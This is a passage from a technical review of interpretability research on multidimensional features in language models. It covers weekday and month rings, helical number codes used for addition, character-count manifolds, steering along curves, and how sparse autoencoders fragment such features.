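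The uniqueness theorem also doesn't guarantee that the data can be split into smaller parts. If everything in the data depends on everything else, the only irreducible part is the whole vector. Photographs may well be like this, because a shared contrast factor links all the filters in a patch. In practice, independent subspace analysis finds groups that are as independent as possible, and the theorem does not cover those.

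### Why sparse features need the mixture condition

Independent subspace analysis has no counterpart to the mixture condition. The condition matters because most features in a network are inactive most of the time, and Engels and colleagues consider a feature's values only on inputs where it is active.

Suppose two binary features are each on for 1% of inputs, independently of each other. Over all inputs, the mutual information between them is zero. But a candidate two-dimensional feature made from the pair is active only when at least one of them is on. Among those inputs, each feature is on alone 49.7% of the time, and both are on 0.5% of the time. If one is off, the other must be on, so the mutual information rises to 0.96 bits out of a possible 1. Without the mixture condition, almost any two rare features would therefore look like one inseparable feature. The condition classifies such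 pairs as two separate features because each is exactly zero on about half of the inputs where the pair is active.

Independent subspace analysis avoids this problem because it measures dependence over all the data, but it could still group the breeds of dog into one feature. Mutually exclusive categories depend on one another over the whole dataset, so by Theis's definition a one-hot code for three breeds is a single irreducible component. Engels and colleagues count it as a combination of simpler features, which is also correct by their definition, because they consider whether the parts ever appear together as well as whether they vary independently.

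Under the multidimensional superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, an activation with d numbers is a sum of irreducible features in small, nearly perpendicular subspaces. These subspaces must be δ-orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from any two of them is at most δ in size. This is stricter than the original superposition hypothesis, because any multidimensional feature can be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones, but not every collection of one-dimensional features forms irreducible subspaces.

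They also prove that there is room for such features. The construction bundles nearly perpendicular vectors into groups. If no two vectors have a dot product above 0.01, for example, then bundling them in pairs gives planes that are δ-orthogonal with δ of about 0.02. For subspaces of up to k dimensions, the number that fits is at least

(1/k)·exp(C·d·δ²/k²)

for some constant C. The number still grows exponentially with d, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. Their upper limit is far higher, so the true cost of extra dimensions is uncertain. If it is close to the guaranteed figure, a network would have a strong incentive to store each feature in as few dimensions as possible. The uniqueness theorem doesn't extend to this setting because, like ICA, it needs an invertible matrix.

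### Linear, but not one-dimensional

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a multidimensional feature, such as a plane that represents the weekdays, is compatible with the idea that networks represent things linearly. He said that an earlier definition he had helped to write had conflated two claims. The first is that each feature is a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense: the representations of several features add up, and making a feature stronger scales its representation. Olah thinks the second claim is much deeper. If it were false, researchers would have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights, whereas most of their work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

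Scaling constrains the shape of a feature because each point on its manifold must lie on a ray from zero, along which the strength changes but the meaning stays fixed. Any change in meaning therefore requires a change of angle. The weekdays seem to fit this. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues examined, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) mostly reflected intensity and set the radius of the circle, so the shape resembled a cone. Rays also explain why a linear probe for "Tuesday" can succeed, since Tuesday alone is still a direction.

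If each day has its own ray, the days could be counted as seven features instead of one. Olah suggests that continuity would favour a single feature. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence of a real continuum. He was not confident that any of these definitions would last, and he asked readers to treat the note like preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting.

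A ring can arise from one-dimensional features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each word was a separate on-off feature by construction. When they compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The correlations between month words in the text already followed this circle, and the autoencoder could use them. The direction for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", although interference between features is usually harmful.

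In a passage that mentions only one month, the month's contribution in that plane is one of twelve points on a ring. Those points have the same distribution as a single circular feature with twelve values, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. Prieto and colleagues' result means that a high score on both indices is compatible with a set of ordinary features whose directions form a ring, though they do not claim that every such structure comes from correlations.

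### What lies between the weekdays?

We can apply Olah's continuity test to the weekdays. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In the plane where the model represents weekdays, the early phrase shifted towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, as we would expect if the model represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the effect more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The points moved in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the average activations for different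 hours lay outside the weekday plane. The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, with empty arcs between them.

These results are evidence against a continuum of time around the ring, but they don't make the weekdays reducible, because seven separate points on a circle can still be irreducible. The distance from the centre does seem to vary continuously. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved along the rays of the individual days, not around the ring from one day to the other. By Olah's test this favours seven one-dimensional features, but the weekdays are still one irreducible feature by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

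The distribution of values also can't show what the network does with them. Engels and colleagues accept this limitation and sketch an alternative based on interventions. It uses a set of prompts and a measure of the output, such as the predicted day. A subspace qualifies if copying its contents from one prompt's activation into another's always produces the first prompt's output. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest qualifying subspace has more than one dimension. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires a prepared set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search for unknown features.

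The distinction matters for Gupta and colleagues' clock times. The small shifts around the ring were systematic, so someone looking only at the statistics could mistake them for a code for the time of day. But pushing the activation around the ring, in prompts whose answer was an hour, barely changed the predicted hour. A push of the same size outside the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

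## Do language models use circular and curved features?

Researchers test whether a network uses a ring in its activations by moving an activation to a different point on the ring and checking whether the output changes to match. Engels and colleagues did this for arithmetic on days of the week and months. Later work confirmed that the rings exist but revised the explanation of what they do.

### Moving a day around the ring

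The weekday prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining the seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and the same scheme for months gave 144. The table shows how many each model answered correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
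| Same answer every time | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 also represents days and months as rings, but it does no better at arithmetic with them than if it always gave the same answer. A ring is therefore not enough to do the arithmetic, and something other than the arithmetic must explain why GPT-2 has one. Mistral and Llama fail at bare sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which are the same problem without the weekdays.

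To find the ring, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the token that names the starting day and kept the first five principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They then trained a circular probe, a linear map from those five numbers to the cosine and sine of the day's angle. This is a weak test for weekdays because the probe has five adjustable numbers for each coordinate and only seven days to place, so it could get fairly close to a circle with the days in almost any order. The rings that appeared at many layers in the first two principal components are more persuasive because finding those components doesn't use labels.

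The intervention starts from the average activation over all the prompts in the task and shifts it within the plane of the ring until the probe's output matches the coordinates of a new day, such as Friday instead of Monday. These coordinates are calculated from the formula for a circle rather than taken from a prompt about Friday. The activation outside the plane stays at the average, which removes any other trace of Monday that later layers could have used. Using every other day or month as the target gives 294 interventions per layer for weekdays and 1,584 for months. The measure of success was the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one.

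In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, patching the ring worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually beat swapping only the five principal components, but that comparison is less fair because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any remaining information about the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

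Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday test in Mistral with a plane found by clustering an autoencoder's latents. At layer 8, the average score difference was −2.01 for this plane and −2.58 for the probe's plane (more negative is better). When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the probe's plane had no effect (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. They suggest that the autoencoder may have found something closer to what the model uses, though this result covers one task in one model.

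They also moved the activation off the ring, to 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre. The predicted day depended mainly on the angle, and they took this to mean that Mistral treats the plane as a single two-dimensional representation.

But a model with seven separate detectors would produce the same pattern as one that used the angle itself. Later layers could contain one detector per day, each responding to a single direction. For an activation with angle θ and length r, the detector for the day at angle θₖ would respond with r·cos(θ − θₖ). At any length above zero, the strongest response would come from the detector for the day nearest in angle, so the map of predictions would consist of seven wedges.

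Gupta and colleagues, who found that clock times barely moved activations around the ring, also measured how strongly the weekday output reacts to small movements within the disc. In the three models they tested, the output is more sensitive between the days than at them. A model that sorts inputs into seven categories would behave this way, whereas one that uses a continuous angle should react about equally everywhere.

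### Adding on several circles

Numbers give a better case for computation on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and the pair

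cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a steady drift along a line makes a helix. For whole numbers the sine with period 2 is always zero, so that "circle" is really a single direction separating even from odd.

Addition is easy in this code because adding numbers means adding angles. Take 37 + 48 = 85:

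| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum, which is the angle of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° |

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Patching in the true activation raised it by 8.34, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data.

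In GPT-J, attention heads, which carry information between tokens, copy the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18, which process each token separately, then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. However, the helix does not fully describe how the model represents numbers. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the nine principal components worked better than the helix.

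Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found calendar rings in Llama-3.1-8B at the token that names the month or day, but found that the model does not add months on a circle with a period of 12. At the final token in layer 18, it combines the month with the number of months to add, and no ring appears at that token until layers 22 to 25.

Layer 18 holds an ordinary sum. August is the eighth month, so for "six months after August" the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction, from a month question into an addition prompt, made it output 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March, gave different numbers.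 They would be the same point on a ring of twelve months, so the model can't be rotating around that ring. The mechanism also explains why most errors on shorter offsets occur on questions whose answer runs past the end of the cycle.

The addition itself uses circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues traced most of it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. Switching these off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into clusters by period. Each neuron in the period-5 cluster writes along its own direction in a shared plane, and their outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo 5. Single directions would describe this poorly, because no one neuron's direction represents the answer.

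Probes trained only on plain addition could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. Steering them required scaling the circles to ten times their usual size, so these features may not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

None of this contradicts the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day at its own token, before the model does any addition. The model does get the day from the plane at that token. Their stronger claim, that the ring is the fundamental unit of computation for the task, looks doubtful for Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues don't assume that their mechanism extends to other models, and they didn't test subtraction or the distance between two months.

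### Counting characters

Some of the best evidence that a model uses a curved feature comes from the task of predicting line breaks. Much of the text models train on has lines of fixed width, so a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives the text as tokens rather than as a printed page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks correctly by about the third line.

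When the researchers averaged the activations for each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The count therefore doesn't lie along one direction, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985. They argue that a curve through a few dimensions is a compromise, because a single dimension would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart and 150 perpendicular ones would be wasteful.

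Removing this six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also changed the model's character count in a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

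They also found how the model uses the curve. The model represents the line width on a second curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at an offset, which produces a strong match when the number of characters left falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. These heads operate on a whole subspace, which is a much stronger reason to treat the subspace as a unit than a ring in a plot is. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues hold that the same computation has two valid descriptions, one as a curve and one as ten autoencoder-like features that each cover a range of counts.

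The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its existence. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to character counts from 20 to 300 and obtained an R² of only 0.18. Deleting the helix's dimensions made little difference at ordinary line widths, but the damage grew as lines got longer. After fine-tuning towards a perfect helix, the model misplaced line breaks by an average of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 after fine-tuning towards an evenly spaced line and 4.6 after training on the task itself.

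### Steering along a curve

If a feature lies on a curve, moving an activation along the curve should change the output in an orderly way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this with several concepts in Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* For each concept, they filled a template with different values and plotted the principal components of the layer-19 activations. Ages, temperatures and days formed smooth curves. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. The same happened when the model named colours from hex codes or described temperatures in words.

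A smooth change is weak evidence for a curve, because a gradual mixture of two separate directions would also shift the probabilities gradually. Neighbouring values are also too close together to distinguish a curved path from a straight one. If the weekdays form a regular heptagon, the midpoint of the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday is at 90% of the ring's radius. Tuesday and Friday make a better test, because the midpoint of the line between them is at only 22%.

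*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along a fitted curve of activations with steering in a straight line, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and 50 steps between every pair of values. The model's output probabilities for the days also form a curve. Steering along the activation curve kept the outputs close to this output curve, while straight-line steering took them far from it. The experimenters then searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs, and found much the same path as the fitted activation curve.

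*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line steering failed in a similar way when a model's predictions followed a normal distribution. The aim was to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Straight-line steering reached the right mean but made the spread much too wide, whereas steering along the curve preserved the distribution's shape.

This is good evidence that the region between known values matters for numerical predictions like these, but it is weaker evidence for weekdays. A curve fitted through the averages for the seven days passes close to activations that the model normally produces, so it would also work if the days were seven separate points.

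### Why would text produce a circle?

GPT-2 could contain rings it doesn't use because their shape comes from the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete version of this explanation. It starts with word embeddings, simple models that assign a vector to each word using only how often pairs of words occur near each other. For months, this frequency depends mostly on how far apart the two months are in the year, so January and March occur near each other about as often as June and August.

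Write C(i − j) for the strength of the association between months i and j, after correcting for how common each word is. Because C depends only on the distance, a wave that repeats once a year keeps its form when the table of associations acts on it:

Σⱼ C(i − j)·cos(2πj/12) = λ·cos(2πi/12)

where λ = Σₘ C(m)·cos(2πm/12). The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the table. The sine wave is another, with the same λ. Word embeddings learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and an equal cosine and sine place the twelve months on a circle. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues if associations fade smoothly with distance, so the circle appears in the first two principal components. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples.

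Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Prieto and colleagues, whose autoencoder also arranged the months in a circle, had likewise traced it to correlations between words, but without this theory of its shape.

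The theory also predicts that the ring is not flat, because a second wave, with two cycles a year, bends it up and down twice, like the rim of a saddle. If associations decay exponentially, the size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ measures how slowly they decay. The second wave is then always more than half as large as the once-a-year wave.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already noticed such a distortion. When they plotted Mistral's weekday and month activations in three dimensions, the rings that Engels and colleagues had found also bent back and forth along the third dimension. A representation of seven evenly spaced days can contain waves of one, two and three cycles a week, which together take six dimensions. The plane in which the weekdays form a ring may therefore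 be only the most visible part of a larger subspace.

Modell and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from the concept instead of the text. They assume that each value of a concept has its own direction in the activations and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The directions must then form a shape with the same topology as the concept, such as a loop for dates or a curve with two ends for years. To check this, they measured the position of each twentieth-century year along the curve in GPT-2's activations. The rank correlation with the true order was between 0.97 and 1, depending on the measure. They suggest that the curve bends because the next layer begins with a linear operation, which can compute more functions of the value when the curve winds through more dimensions. For example, it can compute the value's square as well as the value itself. A curved representation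 would therefore be useful, but Karkada and colleagues explain how one can arise even where it has no use.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the statistical account's proof beyond circles and lines to other symmetries, and use it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere. These proofs concern word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found that large language models also match the theory well, but these models use context, which the theory leaves out. For instance, when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the ring of months became rounder from layer to layer.

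### How much can a plot of a curve prove?

Principal component analysis can produce curves that are artifacts of the method. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss work showing that data that only change smoothly over time or space yield oscillating principal components. Plotting one of these components against another gives a shape that looks meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that even a random walk can produce such a shape. If each point is the previous one plus a random step in many dimensions, the first principal component follows half a cosine wave and the second a full one, so plotting them against each other gives a smooth arc.

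An arc for age or temperature therefore shows little more than that neighbouring values have similar activations. A closed ring is harder to explain this way, because nothing in a random walk would tend to bring December back beside January. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 distinct ways, and twelve months in about 20 million, so the calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance. It could still come entirely from the statistics of the text.

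The choice of prompts is another reason for caution. If a template varies only the temperature, temperature will dominate the principal components even if it contributes little to ordinary activations. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope". Averages over varied text are less prone to this problem, and the character-count curve came from such averages. Gupta and colleagues got their seven weekday clusters from 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday, about a third of which they used only to locate the plane.

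There are still fairly few clear cases. Engels and colleagues did not know why their search found so few interpretable multidimensional features. They may have failed to recognise some, most may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have been too weak, or there may not be many. Researchers have since added colours, ages, temperatures and character counts, but mostly by starting with a variable already in mind. Gurnee and colleagues note that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise.

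## What does an ordinary sparse autoencoder do with a multidimensional feature?

Sparse autoencoders can find a concept without anyone parametrising it first, so they seem a natural way to search for more rings and curves. But each latent has only one direction, so the autoencoder needs several latents to represent a ring. How many it uses, and whether they fire together or separately, depends on how many may be active at once, the sparsity penalty and the shape of the feature.

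### Covering a circle

Take a feature whose values fill a circle of radius 1, and suppose that only one latent may fire on each input. For now, let its strength be positive or negative, so that it can reach every point on a line through the centre. A point on the circle at an angle φ from that line lies at a distance sin φ from it. The line therefore covers the point to within an error ε if φ is at most arcsin ε. Since the line crosses the circle twice, it covers two arcs of 2·arcsin ε each, and covering the whole circle takes

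N = π / (2·arcsin ε)

directions, rounded up. An error of a tenth of the radius needs 16 directions, and an error of a hundredth needs 158. Latents in an ordinary SAE can't have negative strengths, so each covers only one of the two arcs, and the numbers become 32 and 315.

If two latents can fire together, two perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct every point in a plane exactly. If activations must be non-negative, four latents are enough, one for each end of the two axes. The seven weekdays lie on seven rays, so seven latents firing one at a time can reconstruct them perfectly at any strength.

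Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this count to features with more dimensions. Suppose that a feature spans d dimensions, that its values lie at a distance t from zero, and that at most k latents may fire on it, with k smaller than d. The number of directions needed for an error of ε is then at least

C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

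where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat subspace of at most k dimensions, and the share of the sphere within ε of that subspace shrinks like (ε/t)^(d − k). N directions offer at most k·Nᵏ ways of choosing up to k of them, so Nᵏ must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d − k) if the choices are to cover the feature. For the circle the exponent is 1, which matches the tenfold rise from 16 to 158. For a six-dimensional feature, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000 if one latent may fire, by 100 if two may and by 10 if three may. If six may fire, a basis of six directions is enough.

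These numbers are a worst case, because the theorem assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, lie only on a curve that winds through six dimensions. The number of directions needed to cover a curve one latent at a time grows only like 1/ε, however many dimensions the curve passes through.

The limit on k matters even more. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove a version for activations that contain noise and other features, but in that version k counts all the latents active on the input. SAEs trained on language models often allow 64 or more active latents, so the theorem doesn't imply that they must split a ring. They might still split it if other features leave too few latents for it.

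Dalili and Mahdavi used planted features to show when that happens. They generated activations in 768 dimensions, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on these activations and counted, for each feature, how many latents made up 90% of the autoencoder's output in the feature's subspace.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents used, 64 active | Latents used, 32 active |
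|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the autoencoder used about two latents per dimension, as we would expect if it had one for each direction along each axis. Four 16-dimensional features need 64 active latents in total, so halving the limit to 32 left too few. The largest features then split across hundreds of latents that formed a poor basis, and the share of variance these latents explained within the subspace fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. Features with up to 12 dimensions were almost unaffected. A low limit on active latents can therefore cause severe splitting, but in this test it did so only for features with many more dimensions than a ring.

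### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

Even an autoencoder with enough latents to form a basis may not learn one. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latent strengths, and with a basis this sum varies around the circle. A point on one of the axes needs a single latent of strength 1. A point halfway between two axes needs two latents of strength 0.71, or 1.41 in total, although the feature is no stronger there. An additional latent along the diagonal would reduce the total to 1.

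Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, because of this, adding directions can always lower the loss. They write the loss as ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the factor of ½ means that each strength shrinks by λ instead of λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the best code for the halfway point has two strengths of 0.61, which leaves an error of 0.1 in each coordinate. Adding the diagonal latent with a tiny strength δ lowers the reconstruction term by about 0.141δ and raises the penalty by only 0.1δ. Once that latent is available, the best code uses it alone, and the loss drops from 0.131 to 0.095.

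The theorem covers any feature of two or more dimensions whose values fill a sphere evenly, provided that λ is less than t/√d. Adding any direction in the feature's subspace then lowers the average loss, unless it copies or mirrors a basis direction. If some of the latents duplicate basis directions, turning one of the duplicates very slightly also lowers the loss, so the extra directions don't require a wider autoencoder.

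The result applies only to the L1 penalty, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that it does not establish the same preference for TopK. It also assumes that an optimiser finds the best strengths separately for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder has to compute them in a single step.

If an L1 autoencoder has N non-negative latents evenly spaced around the circle, the activations needed to reconstruct a point exactly sum to (N/π)·tan(π/N) on average. That is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Adding latents always reduces this sum, and therefore the L1 penalty, but most of the reduction comes from the first few extra latents.

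Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found similar results with trained autoencoders. L1 autoencoders tiled a circle with ever shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss could keep falling until there were at least 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold, levelled off at the same point.

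The encoder probably explains this apparent conflict with the theorem, whose argument for a diagonal latent works at any distance from the centre if λ is small enough. To fire only within 15 degrees of its direction when the radius is 1, a latent needs a threshold of cos 15° ≈ 0.97. With that threshold, it would never fire at a radius of 0.5, and at a radius of 2 it would fire up to 61 degrees away. Because the range of angles changes with the radius, an autoencoder with this kind of encoder can't reach the lower loss that ideal codes would allow. The weekday activations that Engels and colleagues examined did vary in their distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues think this variation is probably the strongest argument against the worry that autoencoders will use very many latents on a single manifold.

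### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, the same small group of latents fires on every value, and only their strengths change from one value to the next. The group may be as small as the number of dimensions the manifold spans. In shattering, each latent responds to its own stretch of the manifold and stays at zero elsewhere. In dilution, several latents fire on each value, the sets for neighbouring values overlap, and no small group represents the whole manifold.

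For the weekdays, capture would mean that the same few latents fire on Wednesday and Thursday in different proportions. Under shattering, one latent would fire on Wednesday and a different one on Thursday. Under dilution, perhaps a dozen latents would fire on Wednesday, and some of them would also fire on Thursday.

The definition of capture is slightly too strict for non-negative latents. It allows two latents for a ring, but a ring centred on zero needs at least three, because two latents that can only add can't reach the far side. An autoencoder could therefore narrowly fail to meet the definition and still be compact.

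Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when the dictionary contains a suitable group of k directions and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the whole dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a ring. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle already break this condition, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing latents, so it doesn't show that training will produce capture.

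To see what training produces, they placed 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions best covered it, switched off the rest and measured how much of the manifold the chosen latents could reconstruct.

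The autoencoders passed through all the regimes as the budget of active latents grew. With a very small budget, unrelated manifolds shared latents and were shattered. A moderate budget gave the most compact groups. A large budget led to dilution, with many redundant latents firing on each point, so too large a budget can also fragment a feature.

Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaks near four active latents, one for each manifold present. This is puzzling because a circle needs two at a time and a sphere three, and averaged across the eight shapes, four manifolds need about ten. In the same experiment, patterns in which latents fired together separated the manifolds most cleanly at budgets of roughly 8 to 16, which is more consistent with that estimate.

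### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues next trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Three were L1, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. The fourth, BatchTopK, applies the budget to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. The fifth, Matryoshka, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The manifolds included the ages, temperatures, colours, years and weekdays they had used to test steering.

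None of the autoencoder types achieved compact capture. As the experimenters allowed more latents for each manifold, the variance explained kept rising, and it levelled off well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold seemed to span. Each latent responded to a limited range of values, and these ranges overlapped considerably. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents for the final digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade. For weekdays, different latents dominated near different days. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, whereas L1 autoencoders divided it with straighter boundaries.

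Bhalla and colleagues conclude that trained SAEs are in the dilution regime. The evidence for fragmentation is good, but the amount of redundancy is harder to judge because nobody knows how many dimensions a real feature needs. If the two-dimensional weekday ring is only the most visible part of a six-dimensional representation, an autoencoder that uses six latents for that representation doesn't have four redundant ones.

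Measurements on other models also suggest that splitting is common but often moderate. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that responded selectively to month names in a public SAE for Mistral 7B. The 12 that contributed most to the ring of months accounted for only 28% of the group's activity. They also looked for clusters of similar decoder directions and divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral and 2.18 for an SAE trained on GPT-2. Even perpendicular directions would give a ratio of about 1.25, so the typical cluster is redundant, but far less so than the worst planted case, which had hundreds of latents.

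### Do manifolds crowd out rarer features?

If common manifolds keep absorbing latents, a larger autoencoder may discover fewer new features than its size suggests. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. An SAE has N latents to divide among features. Feature i appears in a fraction pᵢ of the inputs and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ latents, and the best allocation minimises

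Σᵢ pᵢ·Lᵢ(nᵢ)

An on-off feature needs only one latent, so if all features were on-off, an autoencoder with N latents would represent the N most common ones. But if the loss on a manifold keeps falling as it gets more latents, another latent on a very common manifold may lower the total loss more than the first latent on a rare feature.

The number of features an autoencoder discovers depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones, and how quickly a feature's loss falls as it gets more latents. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), and n latents reduce a feature's loss to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents would discover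 only 25 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to use up most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were used to represent the manifold.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. The value β ≈ 0.05 comes from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When strength varied, the loss levelled off almost at once, which makes β effectively infinite. The estimate of α is less certain. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. On logarithmic axes, the frequencies fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α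 negative and suggest the harmless case. Both readings assume one latent per feature, which would be false if features split across latents.

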